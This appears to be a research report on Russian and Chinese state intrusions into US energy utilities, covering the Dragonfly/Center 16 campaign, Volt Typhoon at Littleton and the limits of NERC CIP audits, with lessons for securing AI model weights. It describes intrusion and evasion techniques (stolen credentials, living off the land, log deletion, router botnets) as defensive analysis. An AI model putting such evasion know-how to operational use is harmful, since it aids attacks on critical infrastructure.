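# State intrusions into regulated US utilities as a test of audit-based security

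## The security rules for US electric utilities and how compliance is checked

Companies that run the high-voltage electricity grid in the United States must follow cybersecurity rules called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nongovernmental body, writes the standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. Auditors check whether companies comply, and those that fall short can be fined. While these rules have been in force, hackers working for the Russian and Chinese governments have broken into American energy companies.

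That makes the utilities a long-running test of audit-based security, in which an organisation counts as secure because auditors find that it meets written requirements. The test is relevant to companies that develop advanced AI, which have to keep foreign states from copying their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Security audits are one way these companies might show that they can. The lessons for them depend on which of the utilities' systems the rules cover and what auditors can find out about those systems.

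### From voluntary to mandatory standards

For most of its history, the American grid ran on voluntary standards, including those of NERC's predecessor, which utilities founded in 1968, three years after a blackout across the Northeast. Another major blackout in August 2003 prompted Congress to pass the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The act authorised FERC to certify a national organisation to enforce mandatory reliability standards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy Policy Act of 2005, P.L. 109-58*. FERC chose NERC in 2006 and approved the first eight cybersecurity standards in January 2008. Audits against them began in 2009.

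Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, which the 2005 law added, sets out who does what. NERC drafts a standard and files it with FERC, which can approve it or send it back but must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise. FERC can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, but NERC still drafts it. NERC delegates much of the monitoring and enforcement to six regional entities, each responsible for part of the country. Changes to the standards take years to come into force. FERC approved 11 revised standards in March 2026, in its *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), and they become binding on July 1, 2028, according to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional entities.

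Congress wrote section 215 to keep the power grid reliable. The section defines reliable operation as running the grid so that a sudden disturbance, "including a cybersecurity incident", does not lead to instability or cascading failures. It defines a cybersecurity incident as an act that disrupts the devices and networks essential to the grid, or an attempt to do so. Copying engineering drawings without disrupting anything fits that definition poorly. The rules may still make such spying harder, but Congress did not write section 215 to prevent it.

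### Impact categories

Under the basic test, the standards cover a computer or other programmable device if its loss or misuse would, within 15 minutes, affect a facility that the grid needs for reliable operation. Utilities group these devices into systems and categorize each system's impact as high, medium or low. The category determines how many of the CIP requirements apply.

The CIP-002 standard governs this sorting. Large control centres, from which operators run the grid across a wide area, rate high. Large power plants, major substations and mid-sized control centres rate medium. FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains that a control centre that runs power plants rates at least medium if the generators it controls within a single interconnection (a region whose power systems are synchronised) had a combined capability of 1,500 megawatts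 or more at any time in the previous 12 months. That is roughly the output of one and a half large nuclear reactors. The same threshold applies to a single power plant.

All other systems on the high-voltage grid are rated low impact. About 1,673 US organisations were subject to the CIP standards in June 2025, and most of the systems they run are in this category, as FERC noted in the Federal Register (2026). Each rating is based on what would happen if that one system failed. FERC accepts that an attacker who struck many low-impact systems at once could do far more damage than any single rating implies, so in March 2026 it approved extra controls for these systems.

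The covered systems are those rated high-impact or medium-impact. They must meet the full set of CIP requirements, with some variation according to how they connect to other networks. Low-impact systems have much lighter obligations. *CIP Low Impact from the Ground Up* (Sopata, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a training course run by a regional entity, lists six subjects that a utility's security plan for these systems must address: staff awareness, physical security, electronic access, incident response, malicious code on portable devices, and remote access by vendors. The utility needs only a list of the sites that contain low-impact systems, not an itemised list of the systems themselves.

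| Subject | Medium-impact system | Low-impact system |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The utility identifies each system | The utility lists only the sites |
| Staff | Training and background checks for people with access | Periodic security reminders |
| Network access | A defined perimeter with controlled entry points | Limits on connections into and out of the site |
| Software flaws and changes | A patching process, records of changes and regular vulnerability assessments | No general requirement |
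| Incidents | A response plan and plans for recovery | A response plan |

The perimeter in the table is the electronic security perimeter, a logical boundary around the network containing a covered system. Traffic may cross it only at controlled points such as firewalls. The rules now in force focus on stopping unauthorised access at that boundary and do not require utilities to monitor traffic inside it. FERC moved to close this gap in *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025).

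Utilities rate their own systems, and the rating determines which security controls they must apply. During its 2025 audits, FERC found that some companies had not counted small generators, such as those on local distribution lines, when they rated a control centre. Auditors have encountered companies that operate more than 500 such generators, with a combined capability above the 1,500-megawatt threshold for the medium category. A company that leaves them out may rate a control centre low instead of medium and never apply the controls that a medium rating requires. The error could remain for years while the company complies with the rules it thinks apply.

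### What lies outside the standards

For a study of intrusions, the most important exclusion is the business network, which handles email, files and administration. A utility typically keeps it separate from its control systems, the computers and devices that monitor and operate physical equipment such as generators and switches. Sopata and colleagues place email, web browsers and word processing on the business side. They place operators' supervisory screens on the control side, along with the lower-level relays and controllers that act within milliseconds. The rules exclude an office mail server because its failure would not make the grid unstable within 15 minutes, even though its contents might be useful to a spy.

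The standards also cover some ordinary office technology because it controls access to a covered system. Perimeter firewalls, remote-access systems and the servers that check passwords can all qualify. FERC warned that outside attackers may compromise such systems and then enter the perimeter disguised as trusted traffic. Even with these systems included, FERC said explicitly that the environment it wants monitored is only part of a company's network.

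Congress also excluded local distribution from section 215. State or local authorities generally regulate these lower-voltage lines, which carry power to homes and businesses. The usual dividing line is 100 kilovolts, with exceptions in both directions, and some distribution companies do have obligations because the wider grid depends on some of their equipment. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity Issues for the Bulk Power System* (2015) noted that the standards did not cover every point where distribution systems connect to the grid, and that those connections might be a weakness. Section 215 does not apply in Alaska or Hawaii, and it does not cover gas pipelines or other businesses that share an owner with a utility.

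The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's mandatory cybersecurity rule, 10 CFR 73.54, requires nuclear plant operators to protect the computers and networks used for safety, security and emergency preparedness. Systems covered by the cybersecurity plan required under this rule are exempt from the CIP standards. An intrusion at a company that owns a nuclear plant could therefore involve systems under the nuclear rule, systems under the CIP standards, or an office network under neither.

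### How an audit works

The regional entities carry out most audits. NERC's rules of procedure require an audit at least every three years for companies that direct the grid in real time. For other companies, the timing depends largely on how much risk they pose. FERC has also run its own small audit programme every year since fiscal year 2016, and its published account of the 2025 round gives a good idea of what auditors do.

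Auditors begin by requesting data and holding online meetings about the scope of the audit. Then they visit the company, virtually and in person. They interview the specialists who run the systems and the managers responsible for compliance, watch staff demonstrate their procedures, and inspect some of the equipment in the field. They also collect policies, emails and logs, and check whether these support what the company has told them. For certain requirements, they examine a sample of the evidence. Much of the audit still depends on documents, and FERC's notice in the Federal Register describes auditors as relying on a company's own documentation to determine whether it complies.

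Suppose a utility must control who can connect to a medium-impact system. An auditor can read the procedure, ask an engineer to show how it works and compare a sample of access records with the list of authorised staff. If these match, the utility has good evidence of compliance. But the auditor has not spent months trying to break in, as a state intelligence service might. An intruder using an employee's stolen account could also leave access records that look normal.

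When NERC or a regional entity finds a violation, it can impose a penalty after giving the company notice and a chance to be heard. It must file the penalty with FERC, which can review it, and the penalty cannot take effect before the 31st day after filing. FERC can also act directly. The maximum civil penalty, adjusted for inflation, is $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. By law, a penalty must bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation and take account of the company's efforts to fix it promptly. Penalties apply only to failures to meet a requirement, and an intruder may breach a company that has met them all.

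### Compliance, secure systems and secure companies

When people call the grid well or badly protected, they may be judging whether a utility complies with the standards, whether an attacker could get into its covered systems and stay there, or whether the company as a whole keeps state attackers out. An audit gives direct evidence only about compliance, and that evidence is partial where the auditors worked from samples.

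Inferring that a utility is secure because it complies with the standards assumes that they are demanding enough to stop the attacker in question. Sopata and colleagues describe the standards as a minimum that companies should aim to exceed. In its 2025 audits, FERC found that most of the procedures it examined met the mandatory requirements, yet "potential noncompliance and security risks remained", and its staff recommended practices that go beyond the rules. Ten years earlier, the Congressional Research Service had cautioned that basic compliance might not be enough for effective protection, because many standards were a response to past incidents. A clean audit therefore does not establish how hard a utility is to break into.

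Inferring that a whole company is secure because its control systems are secure is a larger step, since so much of the company lies outside the rules. An attacker could steal a utility's email, network diagrams and engineers' passwords even if the utility defended its covered systems perfectly. Those thefts would be serious in themselves and could help the attacker prepare to attack the control systems later.

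The meaning of an intrusion depends on where it happened. If Russian or Chinese hackers reached only a business network, the company failed to keep a state out, but the intrusion doesn't show whether its covered systems would have resisted the attack. If they reached a low-impact system, they got past the lighter rules. Entry into a covered system would be much stronger evidence, since it would show that the system was not secure against that attacker. It would count against the standards themselves only if the utility was complying at the time. If the utility had neglected a required control, the intrusion would instead raise the enforcement questions of whether auditors should have caught the neglect and whether the threat of a fine was enough to prevent it.

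To work out which of the three claims a known intrusion tests, an outsider would want to know the impact category of each system the attackers entered and how well the company was complying with the rules at the time. Both are hard to find out. FERC's audits are non-public, and the lessons it publishes from them do not name the companies.

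## The Russian campaign against energy companies

For more than five years, officers of Center 16, an intelligence unit of Russia's Federal Security Service (FSB), broke into the networks of energy companies and their suppliers around the world. Security researchers call the group Dragonfly, Energetic Bear or Berserk Bear. Most of what the public knows about the campaign comes from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and a federal grand jury in Kansas, which charged three of the officers in August 2021.

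The charges stayed sealed until March 24, 2022, a month after Russia invaded Ukraine. *U.S. indicts elite Russian hackers for energy blitz* (Vasquez, 2022) reported that the Biden administration released them as part of an effort to publicise Russia's search for ways into American infrastructure. On the same day, the administration unsealed a separate indictment of a man at a Moscow research institute over malware that disrupted a Saudi refinery in 2017. Alongside the charges, DHS's cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and the Department of Energy (DOE) published technical advice, *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* (2022), which said that hackers linked to the institute had also tried to reach an American company's control systems. The agencies had no information that these hackers had intentionally disrupted any US energy infrastructure.

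According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021), the FSB officers wanted hidden, lasting access to energy companies' networks so that the Russian government could disrupt or damage them "if it wished". Security specialists use the term prepositioning for gaining and keeping access to a network in order to disrupt it later, for example in a war. Prosecutors support their account of individual break-ins with dates, account names and file names. Their evidence of purpose is less direct and consists mostly of the officers' choice of targets, above all engineers who work with control systems and the companies that make those systems. The prosecutors' claims remain allegations. Sobczak and Behr (2018), in *Russian hacking attempts alarm election and energy watchers*, noted that Russian officials had repeatedly denied directing cyberattacks on American targets, including the power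 grid.

### Malware in a supplier's software, 2012–2014

The group began with suppliers. In August 2012 one of the three officers, Marat Tyukov, broke into the website of a foreign manufacturer of control systems, which prosecutors identify only as Company Two, and obtained the administrator's password. In November the group returned and downloaded some of the firm's driver software, which lets computers work with its equipment. During 2013 and 2014, customers who downloaded the firm's drivers could also receive a malicious program called Havex, hidden inside the otherwise genuine software.

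Havex searched the customer's network for control devices, copied login details and opened a back door for the attackers. CISA, the FBI and DOE warned that it could also crash software that control systems commonly use to exchange data. Even if the attackers only meant to spy, they risked interrupting that exchange.

The US Department of Justice says the group used the tampered software and other methods to install malware on more than 17,000 devices in the United States and elsewhere, including controllers at power companies. Prosecutors do not break down the total by country or type of device. In the one American example they give, the malware reached a control-system device at a power plant through tampered software from a trusted supplier. They do not name the plant or allege that anyone interfered with its operation, and the device's impact category is unknown.

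In December 2012 the group also attacked the website of a US firm that advises nuclear power companies and took the usernames and passwords of more than 10,000 people. Hundreds of these users belonged to organisations that the group pursued throughout the campaign, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the operator of Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant in Kansas.

### From a construction firm to a nuclear plant

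From 2014 the group chose its victims more narrowly. In October 2017 DHS and the FBI published the US government's first alert about this phase, *Advanced Persistent Threat Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors*. It distinguished the small, poorly defended firms that the attackers used as bases ("staging targets") from the organisations they ultimately wanted to enter ("intended targets"). Many of the staging targets already had relationships with the intended targets, so their emails would attract little suspicion.

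One of these bases was a commercial construction company in Michigan. In early 2014 the attackers entered one of its servers through a flaw in security software. According to the US Department of Justice, some victims of this flaw had probably not installed an available fix. By October 2015 the attackers had created four administrator accounts on the company's network, with names that resembled routine system processes. In February and March 2017 they used one of those accounts to set up email addresses for four fictitious employees.

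From February 28 to May 31, 2017, they used these addresses to send malicious attachments to more than 3,300 email accounts at more than 500 organisations, over 170 of them in the United States. Many of the emails appeared to come from job seekers with experience of control systems. One, signed "Kevin North", offered more than ten years' experience in controls and software, with a CV attached. When a recipient opened the CV, their computer tried to contact a server the attackers controlled. If the connection went through, the computer would often send the recipient's username and a scrambled version of their password. Attackers who unscrambled the password could log in as that person.

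Seven employees of the company that operates Wolf Creek received such emails within about five minutes on May 5, 2017. Another of the charged officers, Pavel Akulov, had researched the company beforehand. On May 11 the attackers logged in with one employee's details and within minutes planted a program that could give them remote control of computers on the network. Later that day the third officer, Mikhail Gavrilov, placed rigged shortcut files in several employees' storage folders. An employee who opened the folder would send their login details to the attackers, even without clicking on the file. The group added more password-collecting tools on May 15. It used the first employee's account dozens of times up to May 17, and a second employee's account from May 18 to May 29.

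All of this took place on Wolf Creek's business network, which prosecutors describe as "not directly connected" to any control-system devices. That wording leaves open an indirect route, though they do not describe one. They allege that the attackers moved across the network and stole employees' credentials, but not that anyone reached the plant's control systems. The FSB evidently operated inside the business network for almost three weeks. The episode did not test the plant's control systems, which come under the separate nuclear rule.

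Most of the group's attempts were less successful. Many employees at American organisations opened the attachments, but their employers' firewalls blocked most of the malicious activity by refusing the outgoing connections that would have carried login details. In other cases, defenders acted before the attackers could use what they had stolen. The US Department of Justice said that one user's click could still be enough to compromise a company's network. The group emailed more than 500 organisations, so even if defences had held at 49 out of every 50, it would have entered at least ten. Prosecutors do not say how many it entered.

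Besides sending emails, the group altered at least six websites of interest to people in the energy industry between December 2016 and June 2017, so that visitors' computers would send login details to its servers. A computer at Westar Energy, a Kansas utility that part-owned Wolf Creek, connected to one of those servers on April 4, 2017. Prosecutors do not allege that the attackers then entered Westar's network. DHS and the FBI found no sign that the group had altered the websites using zero-days, software flaws that attackers use before the maker has a fix. They thought it more likely that the attackers had logged in with genuine credentials.

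The attackers also used the network of a Pennsylvania cable and internet company to disguise where they were connecting from. They tried to log in to Chinese and European energy companies through this network, and in many cases succeeded. They kept their access until November 14, 2017, after DHS and the FBI had published their first alert.

### What the attackers looked for

The first alert did not name the country responsible. *Russian Government Cyber Activity Targeting Energy and Other Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, published by DHS and the FBI on March 15, 2018, blamed the Russian government and moved the start of the activity back from May 2017 to March 2016. The indictment later dated the Michigan break-in to early 2014, so the attackers had this base more than three years before the first public warning about the campaign.

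According to *Russian Activity Against Critical Infrastructure* (2018), a presentation by NCCIC, a DHS centre that coordinates responses to cyberattacks, the group got into energy companies mostly by using stolen but legitimate login details. Every victim had at least one system that people could reach from outside with a single form of authentication, such as a password. In one case the group compromised a supplier in early 2016, left it alone for over a year, and then used it to get into several US energy utilities.

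Once inside, the attackers looked for information about control systems. DHS and the FBI found that in several cases they reached machines on a company's business network that held data from power plant control systems. They opened reference documents, some with file names referring to wiring diagrams and panel layouts, and copied the settings that staff used to connect to control systems remotely. Investigators also reconstructed fragments of an image of an operator's control screen that the attackers had accessed.

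Investigators may have missed some of what happened, because the attackers deleted logs, tools and screenshots to hide their activity. The official accounts also differ on the extent of the thefts. NCCIC's slides showed the attackers downloading configuration data and images from an operator's screen while working on control-system networks. Four years later, CISA, the FBI and DOE wrote more cautiously that the group had taken information from business networks and "possibly" from operational ones.

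Much of the advice that DHS and the FBI gave in March 2018 concerned ordinary precautions, such as requiring a second form of authentication and separating control systems from business networks. They also told companies to complete an independent risk review of their security "(as opposed to compliance)". They did not explain the parenthesis, but it implies that they did not regard a compliance check as a substitute.

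### The dispute over the control rooms

In July 2018 DHS held a series of online briefings about the campaign, and a report in the *Wall Street Journal* brought it to a much wider audience. Jonathan Homer, who led the department's analysis of industrial control systems, told the newspaper that the attackers "got to a point where they could have thrown switches". According to *DHS Warns that Russians Hacked Control Rooms*, an article published that week in the trade magazine POWER, the newspaper's report described hackers inside utilities' control rooms and "hundreds of victims".

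On July 24, a day after the newspaper's report, DHS spokesperson Lesley Fulop clarified to POWER that the attackers had targeted hundreds of companies, but that the control system they had entered belonged to "a very small generation asset". Taking it offline would have had no effect on the wider grid. A week later, Tom Fanning, chief executive of Southern Company, a large utility, said that the hackers had perhaps reached just "one or two wind turbines" (Sobczak 2018, *Grid Leaders Clear The Air Around Russian Hacking*).

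Homer's remark and the correction are compatible. Homer said at the briefing that the attackers had been able to turn the switches but had not done so, and an intruder who controls a small generator can switch it off. The correction concerned scale. It did not support the idea that Russia had been close to causing a regional blackout, but it confirmed that the attackers had entered a working control system.

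Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, which specialises in securing industrial equipment, objected to the talk of switches and blackouts. He told POWER that the activity was "incredibly concerning" but "more akin to reconnaissance into sensitive networks". The known thefts fit his description, since the attackers took documents, settings and pictures of screens. Rick Driggers, a senior DHS official, also said that his department and the FBI had found no evidence of any step towards shutting down the grid, according to Sobczak and Behr. But Lee's description does not rule out the purpose that prosecutors later alleged, because someone preparing to disable a power plant in a future war would want the same diagrams and passwords.

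The number of victims caused a separate confusion. NCCIC's slides for July 25, the day after Fulop's correction, still listed "Hundreds of victims (targeted or affected)". That phrase puts a company whose employees received a malicious email in the same group as one whose network the attackers entered. Homer said that the attackers had actually compromised "quite a few" of the hundreds of organisations, Sobczak and Behr reported, but they gave no number. The best-known figures for the campaign count different things:

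| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 17,000 | Devices on which the group installed malware, worldwide | US Department of Justice |
| More than 3,300 | Email accounts that the group targeted in 2017, worldwide | US Department of Justice |
| More than 500 | Organisations to which those accounts belonged, over 170 of them in the US | US Department of Justice |
| "Quite a few" | Organisations that the group compromised, in Homer's estimate | Sobczak and Behr |
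| At least one | Control systems that the group entered in the second phase | Sobczak and Behr |

The group seems to have targeted companies regardless of size. Homer said his team had responded to incidents at organisations with a couple of dozen employees and at one that covered a significant part of the country. Tom Alrich, a consultant who follows FERC's cybersecurity programme, told Sobczak and Behr that the hackers had gone after the utilities' suppliers in search of the weakest link. However, he thought the disclosures showed little real progress towards an attack on the grid.

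### The group's later activity

The group continued its work after the publicity of 2018 and the criminal charges. On August 20, 2025, the FBI warned that Center 16 had spent the past year copying configuration files, which hold a device's settings, from thousands of network devices associated with American critical infrastructure. On some devices, the hackers changed the settings to let themselves in. They then explored the networks behind those devices and showed an interest in protocols and applications common in control systems. They were collecting the files "en masse" for possible later use, according to Reuters' *FBI warns of Russian hacks targeting US critical infrastructure* (2025).

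The hackers exploited old equipment and old mistakes. Maundrill (2026) notes in *Russian State Hackers Target Vulnerable Routers Worldwide* that one of the flaws they used dated from 2018, when the manufacturer, Cisco, issued a fix. The FBI did not say how many of the devices belonged to energy companies, and in some cases the hackers may have stolen only a router's settings. The FBI's figure therefore does not measure how many utilities the hackers entered.

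The United States and its partners repeated the warning in July 2026. *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (FBI, 2026) reported that Center 16 was still exploiting poorly configured devices to enter critical infrastructure networks. The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, also described the problem as ongoing.

In Poland, the same group may have moved from collecting information to destroying equipment. On December 29, 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a large plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* because their only aim was destruction.

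At the farms, the attackers damaged the controllers that grid operators use to monitor and command the sites remotely. They got in through internet-facing devices that required only a password, and many of the controllers still had their default login details. The farms kept generating electricity, and CERT Polska calculated that even losing all 30 would not have destabilised the Polish grid. At the large heat plant, where suspicious activity had begun months earlier, security software blocked the program the attackers had sent to wipe the computers.

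In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed that attackers had also entered a second, smaller heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. They stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, interrupting the plant's combined production of heat and electricity. The operators responded quickly, and customers did not lose their heating.

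Investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska found that the servers and routers used in the attack largely overlapped with those of the Center 16 group, and described the attack as the first publicly known destructive activity attributed to that group. ESET (2026), a security company, focused on the malware and the attackers' methods, and attributed the attack with medium confidence to Sandworm, a Russia-aligned group known for destructive attacks in Ukraine. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Dragos also disagreed with CERT Polska's attribution. CERT Polska saw some similarities to Sandworm's tools but thought them too general to establish whether that group had taken part.

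On July 13, 2026, Britain and the European Union formally blamed Center 16, according to Maundrill. The British government said the attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, a graver assessment than CERT Polska had given of the attack on the farms. The official attribution carries weight because governments may have unpublished intelligence, but outsiders cannot check it. Earlier attributions have needed correction. In July 2018, Sobczak and Behr reported that experts had tied the American campaign to Fancy Bear, the Russian group accused of interfering in the 2016 election, but prosecutors later charged officers of Center 16.

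The attack does not test NERC's standards, because Polish energy companies are not subject to them. How much it matters for American utilities depends largely on who carried it out. Sandworm had carried out destructive attacks before, but if Center 16 was responsible, a group that spent years gathering passwords and control-system documents from American energy companies has shown it is also willing to wreck equipment.

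## Chinese access to US utilities

On May 24, 2023, Microsoft disclosed that Volt Typhoon, its name for a group of Chinese state-backed hackers, had been breaking into infrastructure organisations on US soil. The Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) published its own advisory the same day. Microsoft had caught the group stealing data in the US territory of Guam, according to SecurityWeek's *China’s Volt Typhoon Rebuilding Botnet*. *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) traces the campaign back to mid-2021 and lists utilities as one of nine sectors it affected.

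Microsoft concluded, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. Nine months later, US agencies made a broader claim with more confidence.

### Why US agencies think the aim is prepositioning

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI published joint advisory AA24-038A, on Chinese state hackers' long-term access to American infrastructure. The Department of Energy and several allied governments co-signed it. The three agencies, which had helped victims respond to the intrusions, judged with high confidence that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon was prepositioning. They believed the hackers were entering office networks so that they could later cross into control systems and disrupt services such as water and power during a crisis or war with the United States.

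The agencies inferred this aim from the hackers' behaviour. A spy normally breaks in to take something, but once Volt Typhoon had working login details, it mostly explored the network, went quiet, and returned occasionally to renew its access. At one victim it probably copied the central database of usernames and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. At another it copied the database twice in nine months. Staff change their passwords, so an intruder who wants to return years later needs fresh copies.

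The group also took an interest in control systems, which are not needed for stealing documents. It tested whether devices in these systems still accepted their manufacturers' default passwords, and at some victims it held stolen login details that would have let it in. In one confirmed case, at a victim the agencies did not name, it moved into a control system and could have reached a second.

Tim Haugh, who led the NSA until April 2025, drew the same conclusion from the choice of victims. In CBS News' *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing*, he argued that they offered China no economic benefit or intelligence, so "the only value would be for use in a crisis or a conflict". Trouble at home would draw American attention and resources away from the Pacific and slow the military's mobilisation. Mike Rounds, the Republican senator who chairs the Armed Services cybersecurity subcommittee,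 put more weight on deterrence. China may never need to use its access if showing that it can cause serious damage persuades the United States to stay out of a fight.

Some investigators think the hackers also aim to spy. Michael Horka tracks the group at Black Lotus Labs, the security research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen. In an interview for *Silent Train* (Zetter, 2026), he said he had seen the hackers take documents on military operations and network structure, and thought they were combining espionage with preparation for a conflict. Haugh, by contrast, said they were not spending their time collecting intelligence.

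The two men may have had different victims in mind. Defence contractors and telephone companies hold much that a spy would want. A small power company holds far less, and what it has, such as maps of its lines and operating procedures for its equipment, is mainly useful to someone who may want to switch the power off. The agencies' inference therefore looks stronger for utilities than for the campaign as a whole.

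China denies any involvement, as The Record's *Volt Typhoon hackers were in Massachusetts utility’s systems for 10 months* noted. In April 2025, however, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had come close to admitting it in private at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, where they linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The American delegation took the indirect remarks as both an acknowledgement and a warning. If that reading is right, it supports the agencies' view of both who was responsible and why. But this is a second-hand account of ambiguous remarks, and China's public position has not changed.

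### Living off the land

Volt Typhoon is known for living off the land, which means using a network's own legitimate tools and accounts to operate inside it. The group usually gets in through internet-facing equipment, such as a router, a firewall or the virtual private network (VPN) that staff use to connect from home. It exploits either a known flaw that the owner has not fixed or a zero-day. Then it looks for an administrator's login details, which it has sometimes found on the device itself. With those, it can connect through the company's VPN and run the company's computers much as the IT staff would.

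According to CISA and its partners, the hackers study an organisation before they enter it, including who runs the network and how people normally use it. At some victim organisations, they may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours, when a login would look odd. They rarely install malware once inside, and they delete selected records of their activity. Krejsa (2025), in testimony to Congress, described a group that obtained valid credentials and then used them to blend in with legitimate activity.

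Security software that searches for malicious programs finds little in such a network. A defender has to notice that a genuine account is being used in a way its owner would not use it. Some victims failed to notice for years, and the agencies saw signs that the group had kept its access to some networks for at least five. Five years before February 2024 puts the earliest break-ins in early 2019 or before, more than four years before Microsoft's disclosure and at least two years before the start date that Bamber and Shelley give.

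A group that holds valid passwords can log out for months and later return, so five years of access does not imply five years of continuous activity.

### The intrusion at Littleton, Massachusetts

Much of what the public knows about Volt Typhoon's activity inside an electric utility comes from one small town, because its utility manager agreed to speak to the CBS News programme *60 Minutes*. No other utility would discuss a Chinese intrusion with the programme.

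Littleton Electric Light and Water Departments supplies electricity to Littleton, a Massachusetts town of around 10,000 residents, and neighbouring Boxborough, about 30 miles northwest of Boston. The utility runs no power plants and is not part of the bulk electric system, the high-voltage grid to which the CIP standards apply. Its general manager, Nick Lawler, gave his account to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for community-owned utilities.

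On Friday, November 17, 2023, Lawler took a call from a man who said he was from the FBI. The caller told him that Volt Typhoon had hacked about 200 infrastructure organisations and that Littleton was one of them, then asked him to click on a link in his personal email. It sounded like a scam. Lawler rang the local FBI office to check and still had doubts afterwards. On Monday morning, agents from the FBI and CISA arrived at his office. (In The Record's version, it was the assistant general manager, David Ketchen, who took the FBI's call.)

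Investigators traced the break-in to February 2023. The hackers had found a weakness in a firewall, stolen login details and posed as an employee, without installing malware. The network was "flat", meaning it had no internal barriers, so anyone with an administrator's credentials could reach all of it. The utility also did not regularly change the passwords on key systems.

Accounts of the firewall flaw differ. In Boston 25 News' *Targeting American Utilities*, Lawler described it as a zero-day, but he told the trade group that an outside security provider had not finished installing a patch. According to the research organisation MITRE's summary of an article in the trade publication *Dark Reading*, the flaw was a year old. Attackers can start exploiting a flaw as a zero-day and continue long after the maker has issued a fix, which may explain both descriptions. It seems more likely that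 a fix was available and that nobody had applied it in time.

#### What the hackers took

Dragos, which worked on the case, told SecurityWeek that the hackers had been collecting data on the control systems (*China’s Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days*). They wanted operating procedures and the spatial layout of the grid, which could later show them exactly where to attack. Dragos has not published a list of the files taken from the network, but its investigation established that the hackers had not obtained sensitive customer data.

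Dragos also said that the hackers had been in the network for more than 300 days. Even if they got in on February 1, only 289 days had passed when the FBI called, so that figure probably includes some of the time after the call. Federal officials did not remove the hackers immediately because they wanted to study the group's methods, and Lawler let them watch for about another month. CBS News described the utility as safe during this period, but the trade group said the decision left Littleton's networks vulnerable.

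#### The sensors and the rebuilding

Littleton had already been installing Dragos sensors, which monitor traffic on the control side of a network, under an agreement between the trade group and the Department of Energy. The sensors had been there for a month or two when the FBI called. After the call, Dragos skipped the planned schedule and quickly brought the system into full use. The sensors helped the utility confirm how widespread the malicious activity was, and when and where the hackers were moving. Lawler said the activity logs made the threat real to him.

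In its case study, Dragos reported seeing the hackers move between machines using file sharing and remote desktop, two ordinary functions of an office network. Living off the land would be expected to leave such traces, and a program that searched only for malware could have missed them.

Littleton then rebuilt its network from scratch, separating the most important parts from each other. CISA helped with the design because, as Lawler said, a small utility does not have the staff for it. The work cost more than $50,000, according to Boston 25 News. CISA later scanned the new network for weaknesses and tried to break into it, a service it offers to utilities for free.

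#### Who found the intruders and how far they got

Infosecurity Magazine's *Volt Typhoon Accessed US OT Network for Nearly a Year* credited Dragos's analysts with the discovery, but Lawler, CBS News and The Record all say the FBI alerted the utility. Dragos's case study omits who first spotted the hackers and credits the company only with tracking them afterwards. The account of the FBI's call is better supported, and the half-finished installation of the sensors probably explains the confusion.

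It also means that the sensors ran for at least a month without prompting the utility to act. Dragos had not finished setting them up, so this was hardly a fair test. Still, the sensors proved useful at Littleton only in the investigation. The warning came from the FBI, and how the FBI knew is not public.

Sources also disagree about whether the hackers reached the control systems, and this disagreement is harder to resolve. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the hackers had access to the control network from February to November. According to MITRE's summary, internal network barriers kept them out of it. CBS News reported that investigators caught them before they had operational control, and Dragos saw activity "close to" the control systems.

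The claim about barriers conflicts with accounts from people who worked on the network. Lawler called it flat, and Dragos listed the mixing of office and control traffic on a single network among the utility's problems. The summary may describe the network after it was rebuilt. The reports may also be closer than they seem, because when office and control traffic share a network, there is no clear line between being near the control systems and being among them. None of the reports describes the hackers operating any equipment, but the hackers had months to learn about it, with credentials that gave them access to much of the network.

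### From the KV botnet to Silent Train

In December 2023, a few weeks after the call to Littleton, the US government disrupted part of the system that Volt Typhoon used to hide. With a court's permission, it cut the hackers off from hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices, as described in Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Federal Bureau of Investigation Shuts Down Chinese Hackers Targeting U.S. Infrastructure*. The routers formed a botnet, a network of devices that hackers control without the owners' knowledge. Many were old Cisco and Netgear models whose makers no longer issued security updates. Volt Typhoon had infected them with malware known as KV Botnet and sent its traffic through them, since a utility is less likely to suspect a connection from an American home than one from China.

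Officials did not expect the takedown to finish the group. Cynthia Kaiser, a senior FBI cyber official, told Defense One (2024) that the goal was to "frustrate, delay and impede" the hackers. According to Axios' *China's Volt Typhoon shows signs of returning* (2024), the hackers soon set up new servers, and by September 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard had noticed their traffic passing through hijacked routers in New Caledonia.

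By then Volt Typhoon also had something better than the KV botnet, a way of stringing hacked devices together into temporary chains. Lumen's Black Lotus Labs calls it Silent Train and published three years of work on it in *Silent Train* (October 28, 2026). The researchers first saw it in consistent use in November 2023, shortly before the takedown, so the group had started on a replacement while the KV botnet was still running.

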